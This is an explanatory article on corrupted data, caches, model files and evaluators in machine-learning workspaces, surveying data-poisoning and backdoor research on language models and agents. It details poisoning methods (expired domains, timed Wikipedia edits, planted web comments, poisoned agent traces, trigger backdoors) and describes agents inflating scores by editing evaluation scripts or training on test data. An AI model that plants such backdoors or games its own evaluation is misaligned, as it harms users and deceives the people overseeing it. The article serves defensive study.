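# Corrupted data, caches, model files and evaluators in machine-learning workspaces

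## What a machine-learning workspace contains and who can change it

A machine-learning workspace is the set of files, code and computers used to train and score a model. An artifact is any file that one step of this work writes and a later step reads, such as a dataset, a saved intermediate result, a finished model or a score. A pipeline is a program that runs the steps in order, often without anyone looking at the files in between. The work may also be done without a person, by an ML-engineering agent, which is a language-model system that edits code, runs training, reads the resulting score and tries again.

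Most pipelines load each artifact without checking where it came from. If someone has altered the training data, a saved result, the model file or the scoring code, the later steps still run as usual and produce a score.

### From 50,000 reviews to one score

Suppose a team wants a sentiment classifier, a model that labels a product review as positive or negative. A collection script downloads 50,000 reviews with their labels from public sites and writes them to one file. The next step, tokenization, reads that file, cuts each review into words and word fragments, and replaces each with an integer, because a neural network computes on numbers. Nobody will read all 50,000 reviews, so the team trusts that customers wrote them and that the labels match the text.

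Tokenization takes time and gives the same output for the same input, so the step saves the tokenized reviews to a cache, and the training script reads that copy. The team then assumes, without checking, that the copy was made from the current reviews with the current tokenizer. Training never opens the reviews file, so keeping that file clean doesn't protect against a bad copy in the cache.

Training writes the saved model file, which contains the classifier's weights (millions of numbers) and a short description of how to arrange them. The evaluation script reads this file. Anyone who runs the script assumes that the file came from the training run and, less obviously, that opening it only loads numbers.

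The script then reads 1,000 test reviews that the team held back from training, runs the model on each, compares the answers with the labels and writes the score. If 880 answers are right, the score is 88.0%. This step requires the most trust from readers, who must assume that the test labels are correct, that no test review slipped into the training data, that the script counts properly, and that the libraries it calls still work as they did last week. The evaluator is everything that turns a model into a score: the test data, scoring script, libraries, settings and any judge model (a second model that grades the answers).

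In a test set of 1,000 reviews, each review is worth a tenth of a percentage point, and chance alone can move a score near 88% by about two points either way. Someone who marks 15 wrong answers as right in the tally raises the score by 1.5 points, which is small enough to look like chance variation.

### Serialization, caches, hashes, signatures and attestations

Serialization means writing an object from a program's memory to a file, and deserialization means rebuilding the object from that file. Pickle, Python's general serialization format, stores instructions for rebuilding the object. These can include function calls, so loading a pickle file can run code chosen by whoever made the file. Safetensors, a format for model weights, stores only numbers and metadata, so loading a file doesn't run code from it, but the weights can still be those of a corrupted model.

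A cache is a store of saved results that later steps reuse instead of computing them again. Each result is stored under a cache key, a label that the program usually computes from some of the inputs. If the key leaves out an input that affects the result, the program may reuse an outdated result. For example, the key for the tokenized copy might depend on the name of the reviews file and the tokenizer's version, but not on the reviews themselves. If someone then replaces the reviews under the same file name, the key stays the same and training uses the old copy. In cache poisoning, someone deliberately places a false entry where a later step will look it up.

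A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing one letter in one review produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) recommend hashes as a basic check on datasets from the web. The provider publishes the hashes, and the downloader compares them with the hashes of the downloaded files. A match shows that the file is the one fingerprinted earlier, but not whether that earlier file was any good. The check is useless if the attacker can also rewrite the list of expected hashes.

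A digital signature links a file to the holder of a private key. The signer uses that key to compute the signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Model signing applies this method to saved weights. An attacker who controls the signing machine can sign a corrupted file, and the signature will verify.

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which process produced an artifact and from which inputs. For the classifier, it would record the hashes of the training script, the reviews file and the resulting model file. This would expose a model somebody swapped in after training, which a hash computed after the swap would not. Vassilev and colleagues suggest attesting datasets once someone has cleaned them. Cleaning needs to come first because a poisoned reviews file can still have a valid attestation.

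### Who can write what

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines a threat model as a description of who the adversary is, what they want, what they can access and what the system treats as trusted. Researchers usually classify access by how much of the model an attacker can see, from query access alone to access to the weights. For a workspace, it is more useful to classify access by which files an attacker can write to.

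An outsider with no account on the team's machines can post corrupted data on public sites, where the team's collection script may collect it. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. An outsider can also publish a model with a backdoor, which is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Researchers have found backdoors that survive fine-tuning, the further training that a user gives a downloaded model.

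An outsider who gains access to the build system, the automated service that assembles software packages and runs the pipeline, is in a much stronger position. They can write whatever that service writes, including packages, cache entries, saved models and perhaps the scoring code. If the service signs its output, the intruder's files will also have valid signatures.

An agent misled by text it reads can also change the workspace. Agents read web pages and dataset descriptions as they work, and a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a page can act as an instruction. This is usually called indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs write access to only one page, because the agent makes the changes using its own permissions, which the attacker lacks.

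The last case involves no outsider. A team tells an agent to raise the classifier's accuracy, and the agent edits the evaluation script or copies test reviews into the training data. The agent is an attacker only in a loose sense, but it does have write access to these files. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, Hamin and Edelman write that scoring functions have to resist gaming by the models under test, and that being able to execute code gives models many unintended ways to solve a task. CAISI built a tool to search its own past evaluation transcripts for cheating.

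### Three results, and how they come apart

An attack on the workspace can have three results. The first is that the attacker's code runs on the team's machines, with the permissions of whichever step started it. The attacker can then steal passwords or overwrite other artifacts, so this result often leads to the other two.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. It doesn't require running any foreign code. For example, an attacker might add 500 reviews, one percent of the total, that complain about a product, mention a rare brand name and are labeled "positive". The classifier may then learn to label any review with that name positive. If none of the 1,000 test reviews contains the name, the score can stay at 88.0%. That score is correct for the test reviews, but it doesn't measure how the classifier handles reviews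 that trigger the backdoor.

The score may be false even when the model is sound. The reported metric is the score the workspace gives, and the reference metric is the score someone recomputes with code and data the agent could not change. A corrupted evaluator makes the two differ. Evaluator tampering directly changes the code that computes or reports the score. A silent evaluator perturbation changes what the evaluator measures without changing its main script or the script's hash, for example through an altered library. Comparing the two metrics can miss test reviews that leaked into the training data, because the metrics can agree while both overstate how well the classifier will do on new reviews.

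The table gives one example for each combination.

| Attacker | Can write | Attacker's code runs | Model's behavior changes | Score is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who publishes data or models | Public reviews, datasets and model files | A downloaded pickle file runs code when the pipeline loads it | Planted reviews teach the classifier a trigger | A public test set carries wrong labels |
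| Outsider who reaches the build system | Packages, cache entries, saved models, perhaps scoring code | An altered package runs when a script imports it | A false cache entry replaces the tokenized reviews | An altered scoring library miscounts |
| Agent misled by text it reads | One page for the attacker; whatever the agent may edit for the agent | The agent runs a command from the page | The agent adds reviews that the page recommends | The agent changes the evaluator as the page instructs |
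| Agent that raises its own score | Whatever the agent may edit | No foreign code; the team already lets the agent run its own | The agent trains the classifier on the test reviews | The agent edits the script or drops hard test reviews |

### Where the NIST taxonomy fits and where it does not

The current edition of the taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2e2025, dates from March 2025. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They treat predictive AI and generative AI separately. The sentiment classifier is a predictive system and the agent that builds it is a generative one, so a single workspace already needs both halves. These are the classes that apply most directly:

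| Event in the example | NIST class | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled reviews lower accuracy across the board | Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 |
| Planted reviews change the answer for a few chosen reviews | Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 |
| A trigger phrase changes the answer | Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 |
| The same, by an attacker who cannot set the labels | Clean-label backdoor | NISTAML.021 |
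| Someone alters the model's weights directly | Model poisoning | NISTAML.011, NISTAML.026 |
| A supplier's model arrives already corrupted | Supply chain model poisoning | NISTAML.051 |
| Text on a web page redirects the agent | Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 |

NIST's record for Vassilev and colleagues lists an error on page x, which contains part of the index of classes, so the identifiers in the body are safer to cite.

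The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues fits poisoned data well but fits less well toward the scoring end of the pipeline, partly because of its scope. They leave conventional attacks, including attacks on the platforms that AI systems run on, to other cybersecurity taxonomies. Their taxonomy therefore has no class for a stolen build password or for a false cache entry as such. The boundary is unclear, though, because they do mention suppliers' models that carry malicious code, which would seem to include a malicious pickle file.

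The evaluator is a larger gap in the taxonomy. "Testing data control" means altering a model's inputs at deployment, so it doesn't cover editing the 1,000 test reviews. "Source code control" comes closer, since it covers the code of the learning algorithm and third-party libraries, but its definition doesn't mention scoring code. Vassilev and colleagues observe that poisoning which degrades a whole model is usually easy to detect because standard measures such as accuracy fall. That holds only if the accuracy figure is correct. An attacker who can write to both the reviews and the evaluator can degrade the classifier and keep the reported score at 88.0%.

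Finally, the taxonomy treats agents as victims hijacked by an outsider. Even the class called "misaligned outputs" (NISTAML.027) covers integrity attacks through injected prompts. An agent that edits its own evaluation to get a better score does not clearly fit any class. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) criticize most security frameworks for assuming an identifiable hostile input, which this case lacks.

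### Intent

Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation in predictive AI as "deliberate interference" with a system. This definition is a poor test of whether an artifact is wrong, though it is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks.

Because the cache's key leaves out the contents of the reviews, an engineer can correct 3,000 labels, forget to clear the cache, and train on the old copy. An intruder could also put that copy back after the engineer has cleared it. The two cache entries can match byte for byte. The classifier is equally wrong in both cases, and the engineer repairs it the same way, by deleting the entry, tokenizing again, and retraining.

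An agent's motive for changing an evaluation script can be hard to determine. Suppose 40 of 1,000 reviews are so long that they crash the script, and an agent fixes the crash by skipping them. The classifier then scores 870 out of 960, or 90.6%. If the script had shortened the long reviews to fit, the classifier would have got only 10 of the 40 right, so the reference metric is 880 out of 1,000, or 88.0%. The agent may have skipped the reviews to raise the score, or just to get the script running, as a hurried programmer might. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), a benchmark for this kind of behavior, treats a mismatch between the two metrics as inconclusive unless there is separate evidence of tampering or leakage. That is a sound rule for deciding whether to accuse an agent, but 90.6% is the wrong score to report whatever the motive was.

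The team's next steps depend on whether the corruption was accidental or deliberate. An accident calls for a better cache key, but an intrusion calls for new passwords and a search through every other artifact the same account could write. Someone who replaced one file on purpose may have replaced others, and may have chosen them to evade the team's checks.

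## The 250-document experiment on poisoned pretraining data

The danger from corrupted text on public websites depends on how much of it an outsider has to post to affect a model. This matters most for pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from billions of tokens of web text, which is more than anyone can read.

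In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues) reported that 250 documents planted a backdoor in models of every size trained for the study, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned share of the corpus hardly mattered. The group came from Anthropic (the company that develops the Claude models), the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which soon becomes an impractical amount of poison because larger models train on more text.

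### Building and measuring the backdoor

To make a poisoned document, Souly and colleagues copied the opening of an ordinary one, added a trigger phrase and filled the rest with random tokens. A model trained on enough of these learns to write gibberish after the phrase. Without the phrase it should write normally, so that the backdoor goes unnoticed. They chose this behavior, which comes from earlier work, because they could measure it in a model straight out of pretraining. At that stage they couldn't have measured a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because the model hasn't yet learned to refuse anything.

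The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. Researchers call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after a 2022 study of how to get the best model from a fixed amount of computation. The group also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual number of tokens, so the smallest corpus had 6 billion. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus and trained three models with different random seeds for each combination, 72 models in all.

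The researchers measured success with perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives N successive tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A perplexity of 50 means that the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Each model continued 300 test prompts, once with the trigger and once without, and the researchers compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text is noticeably worse by then.

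With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed at every model size, but with 250 the average rise exceeded 200 at every size. The charts in Anthropic's own account of the study show results a little less uniform than the headline finding. With 250 documents, the 600M model ended with a rise of about 240, and the 7B and 13B models with 400 to 500. The smallest model was the least affected, even though poison made up the largest share of its corpus. With 500 documents, all four sizes started to produce gibberish at about the same point in training and ended with similar rises.

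### 420,000 tokens in 260 billion

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is about 0.00016% of a 260-billion-token corpus, or one token in 620,000. The same documents make up 0.0035% of the 600M model's usual corpus. The last column of the table gives the number of documents an attacker would need for a 0.0035% share.

| Model and corpus | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
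|---|---|---|---|
| 600M, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% | 125 |
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

In the experiment, 250 documents were enough to poison both the 600M and the 13B model. If success depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents against the 600M model would need about 5,400 against the 13B model. At the 0.1% share from earlier work, the 13B model would require about 155,000 documents of this length. The result reverses the usual view that scale makes poisoning harder, because a larger corpus draws on more websites and so gives an attacker more places to post, while the number of documents needed stays about the same.

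### What "near-constant" covers

"Near-constant" describes how the required number changes as the corpus grows, and doesn't make 250 a general threshold. Souly and colleagues also tried a second backdoor, whose trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The model came from Pythia, a public family with checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout training. The group resumed training from a half-finished checkpoint and varied the share of poison. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. More were needed, though, when the group put many in one batch (the set of examples a model processes before each update of its weights). They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that contain some poison, but they didn't test this.

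The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The group trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the German backdoor's success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, mattered more than the amount of data. In a set of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the group cut the learning rate to a sixteenth.

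Souly and colleagues also fitted formulas to these results. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the fitted success rate S was (2/n)^(0.9^β), where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. For a fixed S, β grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the β needed for S = 80% by about 17%. They warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so readers shouldn't rely much on the exact form. The formula fitted to the Pythia runs doesn't include the size of the dataset.

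The main pretraining runs don't isolate the effect of clean data, because model size and corpus size rose together. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the dilution by clean text. Only the 600M and 2B runs varied the amount of clean data with the model held fixed, and only fourfold, from half to double. Training a small model on 2,000 tokens per parameter is well outside that range. The fine-tuning runs varied clean data a hundredfold with the model held fixed, so they are better evidence that its amount matters little, but for a much shorter stage of training.

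The rule also seems to depend on the attacker's goal. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on covertly poisoned examples to make them favor a target such as Catholicism, and found that the percentage of poisoned examples determined the result. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. This comparison covers only a twofold range of dataset sizes, both with 40% poison, which is very different from 250 documents in a web corpus.

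A pretraining experiment from July 2026 seems to point the same way. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted preferences between rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They held the poison at a fixed share of tokens while the corpus grew with the model, so the largest model saw about 20 times as much poison as the smallest. Before any fine-tuning, the effect was roughly the same at every model size. If the absolute amount of poison had decided the outcome, the largest model should have shown a much stronger preference, unless the effect was already near its ceiling.

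A plausible explanation is that clean text almost never contains a trigger phrase, so adding more of it does little to weaken what the model has learned about the phrase. But opinions about Boeing are common on the web, so more clean text moves the model back toward the usual mix of views.

General damage to a model also depends on the share of its training data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted larger fractions of a corpus and measured how much worse the model became on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, followed Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the share of poisoned tokens and C and a are constants fitted to the runs. They prove that if the training objective depends smoothly on ε near a well-behaved optimum, a should generally be 2, so doubling the poisoned share quadruples the damage. In their runs, a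 wasn't a whole number and drifted with model size and training time, and they spend much of the paper trying to explain why. The relevance to the 250-document result is that an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything needs to poison a noticeable share of the corpus.

This also makes a backdoor hard to notice. Souly and colleagues ran a poisoned Pythia model on seven standard benchmarks, and its accuracy stayed within 0.01 of the clean model's on every one.

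### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and this training might remove the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues found some evidence that further training on clean data weakens a backdoor. When they trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the German backdoor's success rate fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they couldn't explain the pattern from three runs. In the Llama experiments, they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, and training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

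The researchers also simulated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and on Pythia it fell almost to zero. This test favored the defender because the examples directly targeted the planted behavior. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't write such examples, though ordinary safety data may happen to cover the same behavior.

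Souly and colleagues write that they didn't assess whether backdoors persist through realistic safety training, that earlier findings on this are inconclusive, and that more complex behaviors might need more data. Anthropic adds that it remains unclear whether the trend continues beyond 13 billion parameters, and that earlier work had already found it harder to plant vulnerable code or bypass safety training than to produce gibberish. One reason it gives for publishing despite the risk of helping attackers is that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This advantage depends on someone inspecting them and being able to find 250 documents in a corpus of this size, which a spot check of random pages almost certainly won't do.

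*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) takes up several of these gaps. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. The later training was all clean and consisted of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training (in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The trigger made the agent run a command of the attacker's choosing, so the planted behavior was no longer harmless.

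With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the backdoor persisted through every stage. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the planted command. By that count, an ordinary-looking trigger, one that a user's own request might contain, worked on 92.7% of prompts for the final 4B agent, 51.9% for the 1.7B agent and 13.1% for the 0.6B agent. A rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it worked on only 10.5% of prompts at 4B. Allowing 32 attempts inflates these rates, because an agent that produces the command in just 1% of attempts would count as a success on more than a quarter of prompts. Still, an attacker whose trigger appears in many users' requests does get many attempts, and agents built from clean pretraining data never produced the command.

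These results answer the objection that the 2025 behavior was too simple to matter, but they don't show that 250 documents are enough to cause harmful actions. The full poisoning rate, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, is about 500,000 documents at roughly 200 tokens each. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, against 20.0% in the comparable run at the full rate. Their computing budget allowed only one seed, and a larger dose of 0.01% produced a lower result, 0.8%, so noise accounts for a good part of these small figures.

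Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 2025 experiment. A similar amount of poison reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 experiment and an occasional harmful command in the other, although the second model had also gone through three stages of clean training. Hu and colleagues used the same 100 billion tokens for every model size, so their runs can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the data matters. Two of them also worked on the 2025 study, so this isn't an independent replication.

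Other results from 2026 conflict on whether later training weakens backdoors. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment in which a backdoor planted during fine-tuning worked more than 90% of the time when 2% of the examples were poisoned. Clean preference training then deactivated it in a 1.7B-parameter Qwen model. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, preference training barely weakened the 4B agent's backdoor, which went from 92.0% to 91.3%.

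The effect of model size is also in dispute. Graf and colleagues planted an opinion and found that larger models kept less of it after clean instruction tuning, about 40% of the original effect at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command tied to a trigger and found that larger models kept more of it. The difference in what they planted may explain the conflict, because ordinary chat data may weaken an opinion without ever including the trigger. Neither group trained a model larger than 4 billion parameters, so their results don't support confident predictions about the largest commercial models.

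### How an outsider gets text into a corpus

All of these experiments start with the poison already in the training data. Anthropic argues that getting it there is the attacker's main difficulty and that the exact number of documents matters less.

The best-known work on this, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), describes two ways to poison datasets collected from the web. The first is to buy expired domains that appear in a dataset's list of links and change what they serve. LAION-400M, for example, pairs about 400 million image addresses with captions, and users have to download the images from the original sites. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the people who built the list and the people who download from it later see different content.

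The researchers calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000. Another dataset, a list of 700 million images, was vulnerable on the day it came out. Its builders had spent nearly a year collecting the links, long enough for some domains to expire, and domains hosting 0.1% of the images were on sale for under $1,000 in total. The researchers bought a few expired domains, served nothing harmful, and logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a local simulation, 1,000 altered images were enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The researchers looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

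The second method is a timed edit, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. Many text datasets use Wikipedia, whose operators forbid crawling of the live site but publish a full copy twice a month. The copying ran through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before its turn. Volunteers usually remove vandalism from the live page within minutes, but the copy keeps the false version permanently. Carlini and colleagues could predict the moment of copying to within about half an hour for most articles, and from the usual speed of repairs they estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the English copy. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned articles into the copy would take about 3,850 edits. They acknowledge that Wikipedia would probably block an account long before that.

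### What a published hash would catch

A hash list protects against changes to linked files, provided the hashes come from the original files. If an attacker buys a domain in June and replaces a picture, the new file won't match a hash from January, but it will match a hash computed after the replacement.

The same check doesn't help against a timed edit, because the false sentence is already in the article when Wikipedia makes its copy, so any hash of the copy covers it too. Carlini and colleagues proposed changing the timing instead. They estimate that copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from a single edit, because an attacker couldn't predict when a given article would be copied. Wikipedia could also hold each copy for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Patient attackers could still choose articles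 that few people watch.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the builders of six image datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to the most widely used download tool, but users have to turn it on. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes when the researchers updated it.

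Strict hash checking also discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in the original Conceptual Captions set, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A team that requires a match would lose the other 1.8 million, almost two thirds of the images it could still download. Tampering changes an image's hash, but so does resizing or re-encoding by the site that hosts it.

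Language models mostly train on text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies a large part of the web and publishes the result. Buying an expired domain can't alter a copy that is already published, but an attacker can add text to pages before the crawler reaches them. Graf and colleagues examined the simplest way to do this, posting comments on other people's websites. They tested this offline by replacing existing comments in about 182,000 pages from a recent crawl with their own text, then running the pages through the kind of processing used for Dolma 3, a public training corpus.

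They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that were left, 5.5% passed the remaining filters, which were rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses, a filter for English and a quality classifier. A planted comment would therefore reach the corpus from about 0.13% of pages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055). An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000, which Graf and colleagues consider within reach of automated commenting. Advertisements also put outsiders' text on many sites, but they don't work for this attack because their main content never reaches the extracted text.

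Corpus builders designed these filters to remove junk, and the filters remove poison only by accident. They let through 5.5% of poisoned pages, not much below the 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments. Some builders now have a language model rewrite web pages before training, which does more against poison. Graf and colleagues found that such rewriting stripped out gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues used, but about two thirds of their own false claims, written as normal prose, survived with their meaning intact. The most effective poison in the experiments by Hu and colleagues was also ordinary prose.

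## Poisoned training data collected by agents

Developers also train models on traces, which are recordings of agents at work. A trace lists what an agent observed at each step, such as a web page or a tool's output, and what it did next. To save money, a developer may have a large model (the teacher) work through thousands of tasks and then fine-tune a smaller model (the student) on the traces. The student learns to act as the teacher did, including in response to web pages and tools that other people control.

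In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in agents trained on such traces. When an agent observed the trigger, it sent the user's personal details or request to an outside server and then continued the task. The researchers came from ServiceNow and three research institutions in Quebec.

### Where the poison enters

The group studied three threat models. In direct data poisoning, the attacker supplies the developer with traces, some of which pair the trigger with the malicious action. With a backdoored base model, the developer downloads weights that already contain the backdoor, then fine-tunes the model on clean traces. In environment poisoning, the attacker has no access to the dataset or the model and controls only a page or tool that the teacher will come across.

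Suppose a team is training an agent to look up orders in web shops and uses a teacher model to collect traces. One page contains text that browsers don't display but agents read, with an instruction to send the user's request to an outside address. The teacher follows the instruction, which is an ordinary indirect prompt injection, and then finds the order. The team keeps the whole trace because the task succeeded. Fine-tuning trains the student model to predict every action the teacher took, including the leak. Every copy of the student then leaks the user's request when it encounters the same text, so the injection's effect is no longer limited to one session.

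In the web experiment, the poisoned traces also had to pass two automated checks. One language model described the apparent goal of a stretch of browsing, and another graded whether the trace made sense for that goal. A trace can pass the second check even if the agent leaks data while completing the task.

### 100 poisoned traces among 4,000

Boisvert and colleagues used two benchmarks, τ-Bench and WebArena-Lite. τ-Bench has 115 test tasks in which an agent uses tools to serve simulated customers of a retail shop, and WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on websites. Attack success is the share of tasks in which the agent sent data to the attacker's address, and task success is the share it completed. Each training example was a whole trace in τ-Bench and a single step (one observation and one action) in WebArena.

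| Threat model | Benchmark and student | Poisoned examples | Attack success | Task success before fine-tuning | Task success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct data poisoning | τ-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% | 99.7% | 22.6% | 35.4% |
| Environment poisoning | τ-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B | 200 (5%) | 100% | 22.6% | 43.8% |
| Environment poisoning | WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,242 (2.3%) | 91.7% | 0.6% | 16.3% |

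Attack success rose sharply once the number of poisoned traces passed a threshold. Among about 4,000 retail traces, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97.1%. On WebArena, 225 was the smallest number with any effect, and 454 gave 99.1%. These counts are similar to the 250 documents in the pretraining experiment, but the group kept the amount of clean data roughly constant on each benchmark, so the results can't show whether attack success depended on the number of poisoned traces or on their share of the data. When 5% of the τ-Bench data was poisoned, the attack success rate was 47% for a 3B model and above 99% for 7B, 14B and 32B models.

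The group concludes that poisoned agents do ordinary tasks as well as clean ones, though directly poisoned students scored slightly lower in its tests. The 7B student completed 41.7% of retail tasks after fine-tuning on clean traces, and between 35.4% and 39.1% after direct poisoning at three different rates. The 3B student also did slightly worse at all three rates. Chance could explain most of these gaps, and after environment poisoning the 7B student did slightly better than the clean one. A team that has only the poisoned traces has no clean student to compare with, so it would see task success rise from 22.6% to 35.4% and conclude that the training had worked.

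Prompt injection alone doesn't explain the environment-poisoning result. At test time the student saw the same injected text that the teacher had seen, including its instructions. Before fine-tuning, that text already worked on the student in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. Fine-tuning on the poisoned traces raised those rates to 100% and 91.7%. The training therefore made the student much more likely to follow one particular injection, but the result doesn't show that a harmless-looking phrase without instructions would have the same effect. Direct poisoning did produce backdoors with triggers of that kind.

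Clean fine-tuning didn't remove the backdoor. After training on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples, backdoored base models still leaked data in more than 90% of τ-Bench tasks and in all WebArena tasks. The conditions favored the attacker, because half of the original τ-Bench examples were poisoned and the clean training used a tenth of the original learning rate. Reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, starting from a model trained on 5% poisoned data, raised task success from 35.4% to 45.3% but left attack success at 99.6%. This training rewarded the agent only for finishing the task and never included the trigger, so the agent was never penalized for leaking data.

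### Outlier tests on internal representations

A team that suspects its data is poisoned can look for examples that differ from the rest. Two methods from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, look for these differences in a trained network's internal representations, the intermediate numbers it computes from each input.

Suppose 25,000 of the sentiment classifier's training reviews are labeled "positive", including the 500 planted complaints that contain the rare brand name. The classifier learned to call the planted reviews positive because they contain the brand name, and the others because they contain praise. The representations of the planted reviews should therefore share a feature that the others lack. Activation clustering sorts the reviews under each label into two groups by the similarity of their representations and treats an unusually small group as suspect. Spectral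 signatures finds the direction in which the representations vary most and removes the reviews that lie farthest out along it.

Both methods assume that the poisoned examples are a minority and share a strong feature. If a fraction ε of the examples lies a distance Δ from the rest in some direction, the variance in that direction is σ² + ε(1 − ε)Δ², where σ² is the ordinary variance. For the planted reviews, ε is 2%. If Δ is 10σ, the variance is nearly 3σ² and the direction is easy to detect. If Δ is 2σ, the variance is 1.08σ², which is hard to tell from ordinary variation. The methods therefore fail when the shared feature is faint. They also fail when most of the data is poisoned, because the clean examples are then the outliers.

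Draganov and colleagues tested both methods, and two related ones, against the covert poison in *Phantom Transfer*, and none stopped it. The test was hard because, unless they state otherwise, every example in their datasets was poisoned, leaving no clean majority to compare against. They also computed the representations with a general-purpose text model that had never trained on the poison, so it hadn't learned to represent the poisoned examples differently.

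A trigger can also make an input's internal representation look more normal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that harmful requests with a trigger had representations close to those of harmless requests and far from those of the same harmful requests without the trigger. A test that flags inputs whose representations differ from those of harmless text would miss the requests with the trigger.

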